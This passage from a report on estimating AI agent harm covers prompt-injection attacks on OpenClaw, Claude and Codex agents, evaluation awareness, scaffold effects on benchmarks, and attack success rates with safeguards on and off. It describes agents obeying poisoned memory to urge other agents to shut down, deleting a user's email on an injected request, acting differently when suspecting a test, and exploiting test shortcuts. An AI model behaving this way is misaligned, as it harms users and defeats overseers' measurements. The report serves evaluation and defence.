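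Memory adds failures that no single conversation can show. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes how a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash kept a link to the document in its memory. The researcher later added instructions to the document, including one to persuade other agents to shut down, and Ash followed them.

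Some failures happened without an attacker. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept replying to messages it had already answered until its owners restricted it to unread mail. Dull, frequent mistakes like this could account for much of the harm in ordinary use, but testers looking for dramatic attacks may miss them.

Shapira and colleagues invited people to break the agents and did not try to estimate how often these failures happen. Their setup was looser than OpenClaw's defaults, with unrestricted use of the command line and no limits on tools. They also gave untrusted people direct access to the agents' chat channel, against OpenClaw's advice. The setup was stricter than a typical home installation in one respect, because each agent ran on an isolated virtual machine. The study is best used as a list of failures to count in a later survey, since neither its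 participants nor its settings represent ordinary owners.

Tests of other products have found similar mismatches between what agents say and what they do. Chen and colleagues observed that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits often carried out a harmful action and then refused it. This probably happens because the agents send several tool calls at once without considering the consequences of each. A grader who read only the final reply would count a refusal. Chen and colleagues avoided this error by checking the simulated service, for instance for an unauthorised payment. However, their attack success rates do not estimate what customers experience, because an automated attacker had optimised the attacks.

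A product test can also be unrealistic in how the attack reaches the agent. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) criticises a benchmark for OpenClaw-type agents in which the instructions that poison the agent's memory come from the user's own requests, which outside attackers don't normally write. Other benchmarks deliver attacks through emails, web pages or installable skills, which strangers can write. But extending them takes a lot of work, because each addition needs new tasks, attacks and a supporting environment.

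The products keep changing. Mao, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agent*, argue that red teams should keep explanations of failures as well as successful attacks, since a stored attack shows where an agent failed but not why. They had an AI agent investigate Claude Code and Codex. Before writing an attack, this agent stated a hypothesis about a weakness and specified what would refute it. It then ran the attack in a sandboxed copy of the product and kept only explanations that held up in repeated episodes. A weakness involving false claims that someone had authorised an action recurred almost everywhere.

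On new cases, with no further searching, attacks based on these explanations succeeded 14.2 percentage points more often than those from the best competing method. When Mao and colleagues removed safeguards, such as the requirement to say what would refute a hypothesis, success during the search stayed high but the findings worked less well or became less varied. So a high success rate during a search can partly reflect quirks of the test. A developer could retest the confirmed explanations after each update to see whether old weaknesses had returned. To estimate harm, the developer would still need to know how often customers encounter the conditions that trigger those weaknesses.

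### Rare harms and changing conditions

Suppose testers get the shares and the tasks right and see no harm in n independent trials. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n.

By the rule of three, the rate of harmful sessions could still be as high as 1% after 300 sessions without harm. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 harmless sessions, and even at that rate, a product with a million sessions a day would have ten harmful ones daily. OpenAI's large simulation has the same limit. The monitor gave neither model a level-4 flag, which indicates misbehaviour as part of a broader plan. For 54,218 tasks, the rule gives an upper limit of about one in 18,000 for such behaviour, assuming that the monitor would have recognised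 it.

The rule also requires independent trials. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models when the classifier reviewed actions. Dividing 3 by 720 gives an upper limit of 0.4%. But ten attempts at the same scenario are likely to turn out alike. If they always did, the test would contain only 72 independent trials, and the limit would be about 4%. The scenarios also weren't a random sample of the attacks that users encounter. The attacks had been tuned to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who tuned them to the current models might do better.

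Evaluation awareness can hide harm even in a large sample. OpenAI found signs of it in the reasoning behind 9.6% of Astra's simulated runs, compared with 2.8% of Sol's and 0.76% of the original sessions. When the company excluded the tasks on which either model showed such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol.

How much this matters depends on which tasks made Astra suspect a test. If Astra behaved perfectly whenever it was suspicious, and would otherwise have misbehaved in those runs as often as in the rest, the number of flags would rise only from 34 to about 38. The correction could be much larger if the tasks that look like traps are also the ones that tempt the model to overreach. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

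Purpose-built scenarios seem to have a bigger problem. Apollo Research tested Astra in six of its own environments and found signs that it was aware of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. According to OpenAI, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because of this awareness and the short testing period. The two teams may have counted awareness differently, but a gap this wide is a reason to prefer replayed work when testers want to estimate how often a model misbehaves.

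An estimate also goes out of date. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. OpenAI released a new version of the Codex component that reviews actions before Anthropic published the results on 7 August, and Anthropic acknowledged that this could change the comparison. During the *Agents of Chaos* study, scheduled tasks often failed to run until an upgrade on 10 February fixed them. The bug had limited what the agents could do unattended, so a harm rate measured before the upgrade might have underestimated the rate after it.

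Developers can rerun the same sample after each release and update the weights as users change their settings. They can also monitor use after release. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools for signs of misalignment. Flags from that traffic could help it estimate the rate of harm among customers, which it could not get from its employees' tasks, though only for harms that the monitor detects.

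Harm from attacks is harder to estimate than harm from accidents, because attackers respond to the product and to its users' settings. Suppose the rates in the invented example are success rates per attack. Attacks spread evenly over all sessions then succeed 3.9% of the time. If attackers can recognise the permissive tenth of sessions and attack only those, they succeed 30% of the time, even though no user has changed a setting. They could look for targets such as an OpenClaw installation that is open to the internet without authentication. Testers therefore have to forecast where attackers will go, and they can't rely on replaying last month's tasks, because the replay includes only the attacks that occurred that month.

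## How much the scaffold changes the result

A worst-case test needs the strongest scaffold an attacker could build, while a representative test needs the scaffolds customers use. Controlled experiments can show how much the wrong scaffold changes the result. The researcher gives the same model the same tasks and changes only the scaffold, so any difference in scores comes from the scaffold or from chance.

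### One model, three scaffolds

GAIA is a set of questions for general AI assistants. The questions require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning, and a program checks the final answer. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on the 53 public questions in Level 1, the easiest level, and the 86 in Level 2. Each model attempted every question three times with each of three scaffolds. Starace, an independent researcher, registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

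The simplest scaffold was ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model writes a short plan, carries it out, and then judges whether the answer is right or needs more work. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a detailed plan without using tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt, with no rater at the end.

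The table shows the share of Level 2 attempts that succeeded, leaving out attempts that ran into a particular software fault.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

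Opus gained 28 points from a change of scaffold. A tester using only ReAct would have placed it 20 points behind GPT-5.5, while one using only planner-actor-rater would have placed it slightly ahead.

The 28-point gap for Opus depends on how one treats the software fault. Partway through the study, Anthropic's service began to return an error code that its own programming library could not read. The fault affected 314 attempts, all by Claude models using the two planning scaffolds. If those attempts count as failures, the gap for Opus falls to 14 points, and the largest gap in the study becomes 23 points, for Haiku on Level 1. The fault occurred in attempts that had grown long enough for the software to trim their earlier steps, and these probably involved harder questions than average. Excluding them therefore overstates the planning scaffolds' performance, while counting them all as failures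 understates it. The true gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the two planning scaffolds had the same tools, but ReAct browsed the web differently and had no text editor, so some of its deficit may come from its tools. Only the comparison between the two planning scaffolds isolates the effect of structure. Opus's scores on those two differ by less than two points, which could easily be chance. Haiku's differ by 26 points and Gemini's by 11, and both differences are probably too large to be chance. The 28-point figure is therefore weak evidence about how an agent should plan, but better evidence about what a team risks by taking a ready-made setup, since a scaffold normally comes with its own tools.

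Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode, contrary to the original plan, because its costs were hard to predict. A model that reasons before each action may do some of the planning that the scaffolds would otherwise supply, so the gaps between scaffolds could be smaller in ordinary use. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete, all of them for Claude models. The gap between the best and worst of three scores can't be negative, so chance differences would produce a gap even if the scaffolds were equally good. GPT-5.5's 6-point gap on Level 2 could have arisen this way, because a direct comparison of its best and worst scaffolds does not rule out that they are equally good.

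Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold because elicitation would matter less for them. With the faulty attempts excluded, the Level 1 results fit this prediction, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. The Level 2 results did not, with gaps of 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus's gap on Level 1 may be small because it can answer most of the easy questions with any scaffold. Alternatively, elicitation may matter more for stronger models once the tasks are hard. Starace's data can't separate these explanations, and the unequal tools may also have contributed. Since the tasks that worry risk assessors are hard, testers should not count on a strong model to make up for a weak scaffold.

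### Smaller gaps between finished products

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found much smaller differences between scaffolds. It tested Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code on 36 tasks in AI research and development. Each model worked in Claude Code, in the open-source scaffold OpenCode and in its own developer's scaffold. On the best of three attempts, no model's score differed by more than 0.035 between scaffolds, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. The average over three attempts differed more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi. The scaffold mainly affected how reliably a model reached its best result. That would matter to an attacker who gets one try at a live target, but much less to one who can retry in private.

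The choice of model may matter more than the choice of scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which five scaffolds spanned 4.9 points with the model fixed, while twelve models spanned 16.8 points with the scaffold fixed. Twelve scores usually span a wider range than five, but only by about 40% if they vary to the same degree, and here the range was more than three times as wide. The paper also points out that earlier studies of this kind ran each combination only once or twice. With so few runs, it is hard to tell a scaffold's effect from the variation between runs.

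These gaps are probably smaller because the researchers compared finished coding products, which share many features, such as tools for editing files and ways of shortening a long history. Starace compared a bare loop with more structured designs that had different tools. A tester choosing among finished products may therefore risk losing only a few points, while one who writes a quick scaffold for a new test could lose far more.

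A model can have similar average scores in two scaffolds but very different results on individual tasks. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran 570 cases in Inspect, a testing framework from the AI Security Institute (AISI), and again in a scaffold associated with each model's family. DeepSeek scored 4.4 points higher in its own scaffold and GLM scored 6.8 points lower, so a developer's own product is not always the strongest choice for its model. For Claude, GPT and Qwen, the average difference was too small to distinguish clearly from zero. Yet Qwen's results differed between the two scaffolds on 134 of the 570 cases, counting a case as solved if at least two of three attempts succeeded. Qwen solved 75 cases only in its own scaffold and 59 only in Inspect.

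Some of that disagreement is due to chance, because rerunning the same scaffold would also change some outcomes. But two scaffolds with equal averages may still produce different results when testing whether an agent can carry out one particular attack.

The best scaffold can also depend on the kind of task. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), the best scaffold for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek varied across three benchmarks, while the same one was best for Kimi on all three. *Finding the Right Fit* also found that models start almost all repairs themselves, so the outcome often depends on whether the scaffold reports a failure in a form the model can use. An email assistant that sees only "action failed" may give up, while the same model could correct a mistyped address if the scaffold passed on the mail server's message.

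Researchers disagree about how much model rankings depend on the scaffold. The order was stable in *Beyond Final Scores*, but *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can reverse it within one benchmark. In Starace's table, GPT-5.5 leads Gemini with two scaffolds and trails it with the third. The software fault affected neither model, but leads of 3 or 4 points on 86 questions are too small to show which is better.

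### Memory and budget in long runs

The scaffold can affect the result more when a task takes hundreds of steps. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attack will produce more than that. Some scaffolds handle this with compaction, which keeps the information relevant to the task as the history grows. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better with compaction on the company's simulated networks for testing cyberattacks. A team that left compaction out might not notice the mistake, because the agent would still do well on tasks short enough not to need it.

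A long run also needs a large token budget. OpenAI's playbook cites AISI tests on simulated networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget.

One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps, from first exploring a corporate network to taking it over, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. With 100 million tokens per attempt, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the institute tested finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Testers who had stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that none of the models could finish it.

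On cyber tasks, AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. If B is the budget, the success rate is approximately

S(B) ≈ a + b · log₂ B,

where a and b depend on the model and the tasks. Each doubling of the budget adds about b to the success rate. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens takes about 3.3 doublings, and the same improvement again would take a budget of a billion. The rise must end somewhere, since no agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, and AISI warns that its samples were too small to estimate the rates precisely. But while the curve is still climbing, an attacker with ten times the tester's budget can expect noticeably better results.

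Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. AISI measured the length of cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need, and estimated the length that the leading models complete 80% of the time. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend across models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A test with a limit that was ample for last year's model may therefore miss much of what its successor can do.

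Large token budgets do not help on every task. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. Long runs are therefore necessary when testing for hacking but may add little when testing for bad medical advice.

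The effects of budget and scaffold also depend on each other. An agent that has lost track of the passwords it found on the first day of an attack will waste many of the tokens it receives on the second. A team that tries a larger budget without compaction, then compaction with a small budget, might see little improvement either time and conclude that neither matters, although the two together could complete the attack.

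### How scaffolds affect safety scores

A scaffold may also affect how a model chooses to answer, which is what safety benchmarks try to measure. Most developers run these benchmarks on the model alone. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether the scores hold when the same model answers the same items inside a scaffold. The study covered six models available in February 2026 and four properties: social bias, truthfulness about common misconceptions, refusal of harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses.

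Each model answered the items directly and through three scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold gave the model a few simple tools. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviewed the draft answer, and the first copy could then revise it. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split a question into parts, separate calls to the model (the workers) handled the parts, and a final call combined their work into an answer.

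Across 60,112 scored responses, the models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when they answered directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Before collecting the data, Gringras decided to treat differences of up to 2 points as negligible. The plausible range of the difference from direct answering fell inside that margin for both scaffolds, which is stronger evidence of a negligible effect than failing to find a difference. With map-reduce, the rate fell to 68.6%, 7.3 points lower than with direct answering.

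The ReAct result is less reassuring than it looks, because the models used the scaffold's tools in only 24% of responses (3,517 of the 14,441 for which such data exist). The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a function for searching the text of the prompt. The scaffold called the model again only after it had used one of them, so in the other 76% of responses the models answered in a single call, much as they would have without a scaffold. An agent with a browser and a terminal might behave quite differently.

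The effect of map-reduce also varied widely around its average. The rate of safe answers fell by 15.5 points for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek V3.2, but rose by just under a point for Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4. Truthfulness fell by 19.3 points, while the score for refusing the right requests rose by 8.4.

The sharpest contrast between models was on sycophancy. With map-reduce, the share of answers in which Opus resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, a drop of 16.8 points. On the same items, Llama 4's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, a gain of 18.8 points. The average over the five models with usable data rose by only 0.4 points, so a reader who saw only the average could conclude that the scaffold had no effect on sycophancy.

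### What the missing answer options did

Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce interferes with that format. Suppose a question describes two people taking an exam, and the task is to pick which of them cheated. The passage doesn't identify the cheater, and the safe choice is "cannot be determined". The model splits the question and assigns one worker to compare the two people's behaviour. That worker isn't given the list of options and may return a name. The final call then receives the list along with the worker's confident answer.

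Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. The answer options were present in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in no more than five of the inputs at any worker position. Gringras then gave every worker the options in a test of 200 questions on bias and truthfulness. Opus had answered 189 of them safely when asked directly and 157 with ordinary map-reduce. With the options restored, it answered 186 safely, recovering 91% of the loss. DeepSeek recovered 66%, Mistral Large 2 63% and GPT-5.2 40%. Llama 4 recovered none of its smaller loss.

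For most of the models, a large part of the decline came from the scaffold changing the question. Gringras notes that the decline is still real for anyone who runs multiple-choice questions through such a scaffold. But customers seldom ask multiple-choice questions, so the 7.3-point decline is a poor estimate of how much less safe a product would become if its developer adopted map-reduce.

Gringras did not restore the options on the sycophancy items, so this experiment doesn't explain why Opus and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions. A later exploratory analysis suggests that the workers may have been given too much information about the user. When splitting a question, Opus passed on the user's politics, values or opinions on 50% of the items, compared with 26% for Llama 4. Opus resisted the user's opinion on 19% of the items where it had passed on such details and on 46% of the others.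 Those two groups contain different items, so the details may not have caused the difference.

The wording of a scaffold's instructions can matter as much as its structure. In a follow-up, Gringras compared four-call sequences that differed only in how firmly they told the model to check its answer. Firm instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy on the bias questions for all six models, by 2 to 22 points. Most of the loss came from questions that the passage did answer, where the models became more likely to say that it didn't. With mild instructions, the extra calls changed accuracy on the bias questions by less than 4 points. Firm instructions to look for misconceptions raised accuracy on the truthfulness questions for all six models, by up to 19 points. A developer who adds a safety review to an agent can improve one score and lower another.

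The scoring method can also distort comparisons between scaffolds. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by searching for keywords, which would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Scaffolded agents tend to write more before they answer, and a keyword search can wrongly count their reasoning as partial compliance. Capability tests have a similar problem. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after excluding successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut in the test.

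Opus 4.6 was both the main model used to write the testing software in Gringras's study and one of the models tested, which could have biased the results. Without it, the average loss from map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, so the main finding does not depend on including Opus.

Even a perfect version of this study would provide little evidence about catastrophic risk. Its benchmarks record short answers, and agreeing with a user's politics or refusing a harmless request counts as unsafe. They do not test whether an agent could break into a network or help make a weapon, or whether it would take a destructive action nobody requested. Gringras deliberately left such dangers out. The missing answer options have no direct counterpart in a hacking task, so there is no reason to expect the same 7.3-point change there, or even a change in the same direction. Splitting a task could still matter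 in other ways. A worker told to copy some files to another server might do it, although it would have refused if it had seen that the user was stealing them. The study does not show how often that would happen.

### Why testers have to search for the worst setup

For some settings, testers know in advance which direction is worse. An agent with a larger budget or wider permissions can usually do at least as much harm, because it can leave the extra tokens and permissions unused. Testers can therefore set both to the limit of what their chosen attacker could have. This reasoning does not work for scaffolds, because planner-then-executor is not a larger or smaller version of planner-actor-rater, and either can be stronger depending on the model.

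A single setup is the worst case for everything only if it gives the highest risk for every model and every harm. Starace's results suggest that no setup gets the highest score from every model, even on ordinary tasks. Planner-actor-rater has the highest average on Level 2, at 72%, but a tester who used it for all five models would underrate Gemini by 11 points. Planner-then-executor would get Gemini's highest score but underrate Haiku by 26 points. One possible reason is that Haiku writes poor plans and then follows them, although Starace did not test this.

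The worst setup can also differ between harms for the same model. Map-reduce lowered Opus's accuracy on the truthfulness questions by 24.7 points, so a criminal planning a difficult attack would have little reason to choose it. Yet Opus most often told users what they wanted to hear when it ran in this setup. A developer that had found the strongest scaffold for hacking would still know little about which scaffold to test for sycophancy.

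The refusal benchmark penalises a model both for refusing harmless requests and for accepting harmful ones. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless requests fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, and Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. A developer concerned about misuse would worry about Llama 4's result, while a clinic whose patients ask about overdoses might have worried more about GPT-5.2's original rate.

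Experts have not reliably predicted which setup matters. Starace and Gringras both recorded their predictions in advance. Starace expected the planner-then-executor scaffold to do best on questions with attached documents. It did so in only one of ten combinations of model and level, and that result disappeared once the faulty attempts were excluded. The test was weak, since only 16 questions had attached documents. Gringras expected scaffolds to make no difference to truthfulness, but truthfulness showed the largest average decline in the study.

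A thorough search gets expensive quickly. Five scaffolds, three budgets and two sets of tools make 30 setups, and testing each for four harms takes 120 tests per model. Teams can save money by trying many setups on short runs and continuing only with the most promising. But this could eliminate the setup they are looking for, because a feature such as compaction may help only after millions of tokens. AISI is developing methods to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs and to check whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks as its budget grows.

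Starace suggests running at least one alternative scaffold to see whether a score depends heavily on the original choice. This check should use hard tasks, since Opus's scores on Level 1 differed by only 3 points across scaffolds. If several mature scaffolds give nearly the same result, as in *Beyond Final Scores*, a team has some reason to stop searching for a better one, although the highest result found remains a lower bound.

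The results of a scaffold search on one model may not carry over to the next, even when both come from the same developer. Planner-then-executor was the worst of the three scaffolds for Haiku on Level 2, but it raised Sonnet's score by 19 points over ReAct. A team that ruled it out after testing only Haiku, the smaller model, would have missed that gain.

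## Attack success with product safeguards on and off

The effect of a product's safeguards is easier to isolate than that of a scaffold, because a tester can switch the safeguards off and leave the rest of the agent unchanged. Anthropic has published many such comparisons for prompt injection, testing one model against the same attacks with the company's safeguards off and then on. The effect varies widely. In one browser test, safeguards cut the share of successful attempts from 31.5% to 0.5%, while in another they cut it only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

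### How the paired tests work

The attackers in these tests are adaptive, meaning they refine their attacks after seeing how a model responds. For coding agents and agents that operate a graphical desktop, Anthropic uses Shade, an attack tool from the security company Gray Swan. Shade combines automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers' insights, and it gets 200 attempts at each scenario. The current browser test uses attacks from professional red-teamers, with ten attempts per scenario. A program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. Anthropic reports both the share of all attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

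Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls this "a deliberately permissive threat model", because real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are attacking and risk detection each time they fail. But the tests are also easier on the newest models in one way, because Gray Swan trained Shade's current coding attacker on earlier Claude models, and the red-teamers developed their browser attacks against Opus 4.7.

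The main safeguard is a set of probes, small detectors that use the model's internal activity to look for injected instructions in tool results. When a probe detects a likely attack, the software warns the model to treat the content with suspicion, as Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains. The model still has to heed the warning. Some products, such as Claude Code, also offer auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action against the user's request.

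Anthropic argues that the probes and the classifier fail independently, since the probes check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions. But an attack that closely imitates what the user asked for might get past both.

### Browser agents since 2025

Anthropic released the first preview of its browser extension in August 2025. The company tried 123 attacks representing 29 scenarios and reported that 23.6% succeeded without safeguards and 11.2% with them (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". In one attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's email without asking for confirmation.

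The table shows how the share of successful attempts changed in later tests.

| Test | Model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 attacks | First preview | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, automated attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| February 2026, 389 scenarios | Opus 4.6 | 0.49% | 0.08% |
| May 2026, 129 harder scenarios | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026, the same 129 scenarios | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |

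Opus 4.8 had reached a rate near zero on the earlier test, so Anthropic commissioned stronger attacks in more complex web environments. The jump between February and May therefore does not mean that Claude became much easier to attack. Only the last two rows share a set of attacks. The models in those rows also used extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts, while Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were tested without it.

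News coverage of Opus 4.8 focused on the 31.5% figure. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that the agent "got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 shows that this figure is the share of attempts that succeeded. At least one of the ten attempts succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios (62.8%). With safeguards on, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, spread over five scenarios (3.9%). Without extended thinking, 17.8% of attempts succeeded with safeguards off, and none succeeded with them on.

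In July, Anthropic published a new result for Opus 4.8 on the same scenarios, with auto mode as the safeguard. Only one attempt succeeded (0.08% of attempts and 0.8% of scenarios), so the product had become safer in this test although the model was the same. Anthropic tells users of the browser extension on a help page that the current configuration brings the rate below 0.08%.

The May rates also exclude attacks that the agent never saw, which can change how models compare. Suppose one agent reaches half of the planted pages and obeys 20% of the instructions it reads, while another reaches every page and obeys 12%. If unseen attacks were counted, attackers would succeed in 10% of the first agent's tasks and 12% of the second's, so the second agent would look worse even though it is better at resisting the attacks it sees. For its later tests, Anthropic chose environments in which the agent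 always sees the attack.

Without safeguards, Opus 5 resisted far more attacks than Opus 4.8, and no attack on it succeeded with auto mode on. The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* goes beyond this evidence. That result applies to Anthropic's own software in its safest mode, against attacks that people developed for an older model. By the 3/n rule, no successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of about 2% of such scenarios. Auto mode also does not stop every attack. In a similar test of Fable 5, another Claude model, 0.3% of attacks got past both layers, all in scenarios that Anthropic considers low-severity.

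The results for Opus 4.5 are the strongest reason for caution about such figures. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that improved safeguards had cut the attack success rate on the model from 8.0% to 1.4%, a reduction of more than 80%. The company still considered a 1% rate a meaningful risk. When it later tried the professional red-teamers' attacks on Opus 4.5, 17.6% succeeded without safeguards and 16.7% succeeded with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, a reduction of about 5%.

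Anthropic turned on extended thinking and changed its grading method for the later test, so the two reductions are not strictly comparable. But these changes seem unlikely to explain most of such a large difference. The November safeguards were probably much better at detecting the automated attacker's techniques than the professionals'. A developer who quotes a percentage reduction should therefore say which attacks it applies to.

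### What repeated attempts show

The effect of persistence is clearest in a test of Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop, where the agent looks at the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard. With extended thinking on, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model gives these success rates:

| | One attempt | At least one success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Safeguards on | 9.7% | 57.1% |

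If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.178)ᵏ.

This passes 98% at the twentieth attempt and is practically 100% at the two-hundredth. But in more than a fifth of the scenarios, all 200 attempts failed, so some scenarios must be much harder than others, at least for this attacker. The test for later models has 14 scenarios, and the percentages for Opus 4.6 are consistent with the same number, if attacks succeeded in 11 and failed in three.

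If scenario j has success rate pⱼ, the expected share of scenarios broken after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ᵏ over all scenarios. For a given average success rate, this share is highest when the scenarios are equally hard. When they differ, extra attempts are wasted on scenarios that the attacker has already broken or can barely break. In an extreme case, if three of the 14 scenarios were impossible and the other 11 were equally easy, each of the 11 would need a success rate of 22.7% to give the overall average of 17.8%. Twenty attempts would then break nearly all of the 11, and the next 180 would add almost nothing.

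The real scenarios probably vary more gradually. A scenario where 200 attempts fail isn't necessarily safe, since an attack with a 0.5% chance of success fails 200 times in a row about 37% of the time. Still, a developer trying to reduce the risk would learn more by finding out what the easy scenarios have in common than by running another 200 attempts.

Which rate matters depends on how the attacker works. The single-attempt rate applies to someone who plants one instruction on a popular page, because this attacks many agents once each. At Opus 4.6's 9.7% rate with safeguards on, about 97 of 1,000 such attacks would succeed if the page resembled the average scenario. The number could be near zero if the page resembled a scenario that is hard to attack, or several hundred if it resembled an easy one. Someone who wants a particular executive's email can keep sending messages, so their chance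 of success is closer to the 57.1% rate. Anthropic expects both rates to be lower in practice, because the test uses a simplified setting in which the agent can always find the planted instruction.

With only 14 scenarios, the 200-attempt rate is also very coarse. The fall from 78.6% to 57.1% represents three scenarios and could easily be partly due to chance. In the same kind of test, Opus 4.8 appeared to do worse with safeguards, as the share of broken scenarios rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. This rise came from a single scenario in which none of 200 attempts succeeded without safeguards and one succeeded with them. Over all attempts, the success rate fell from 7.14% to 5.11%. The share of attempts that succeed is therefore the steadier measure of the safeguards' effect, although it doesn't show how much a persistent attacker can still achieve.

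### Coding, graphical and browser agents

No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in coding environments, even after 200 attempts without safeguards. In a graphical system, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time, but Anthropic had replaced the original graphical attacker with a stronger one. It did so because the original already had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. The original also had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6, so most of the difference between 0% and 17.8% may come from the attacker. VentureBeat reported that "that same attack" succeeds 17.8% of the time in a graphical system, which the system card doesn't support.

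A few months later, Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker for the coding scenarios as well. With safeguards off and extended thinking on, it succeeded within 200 attempts in 60.0% of the scenarios against Opus 4.7 and 90.0% against Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's table has no new figure for Opus 4.6, but the results for the other two models suggest that the earlier 0% was partly due to a weak attacker. The February results therefore don't establish that coding agents are safe and graphical ones are not.

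Later results cover two models on all three surfaces (the kinds of environment an agent works in). The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with extended thinking on, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Surface | Opus 4.8, off | Opus 4.8, on | Opus 5, off | Opus 5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (40 scenarios) | 7.03% (23) | 2.09% (15) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
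| Graphical desktop (14 scenarios) | 7.14% (7) | 5.11% (8) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Browser (129 scenarios) | 31.5% (81) | 0.08% (1) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

The safeguards stopped about 70% of the coding attacks that would otherwise have succeeded for both models, but only 28% of the graphical ones for Opus 4.8. They stopped nearly all the browser attacks. The browser tests used auto mode's classifier as well as probes, whereas the other tests used only probes. The rows also used different attackers, and the attacker got 200 attempts per scenario in the first two rows but ten in the browser row. The table therefore fairly shows how each tested product performed, but it is weak evidence about which surface is inherently most dangerous.

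Comparing models on the same surface avoids some of these problems, because the models in each row face the same attacker. Without safeguards, attempts against Sonnet 5 succeeded 0.31% of the time in coding and 2.25% on the graphical desktop. For Mythos 5, which Anthropic doesn't offer in its consumer app, the figures were 0.45% and 0.82%. The two models look broadly similar on these surfaces, but in the browser the rate was 0.93% for Sonnet 5 and 29.7% for Mythos 5. Testing Mythos 5 only as a coding agent would not have revealed its high rate in the browser.

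Extended thinking lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. Anthropic doesn't establish why.

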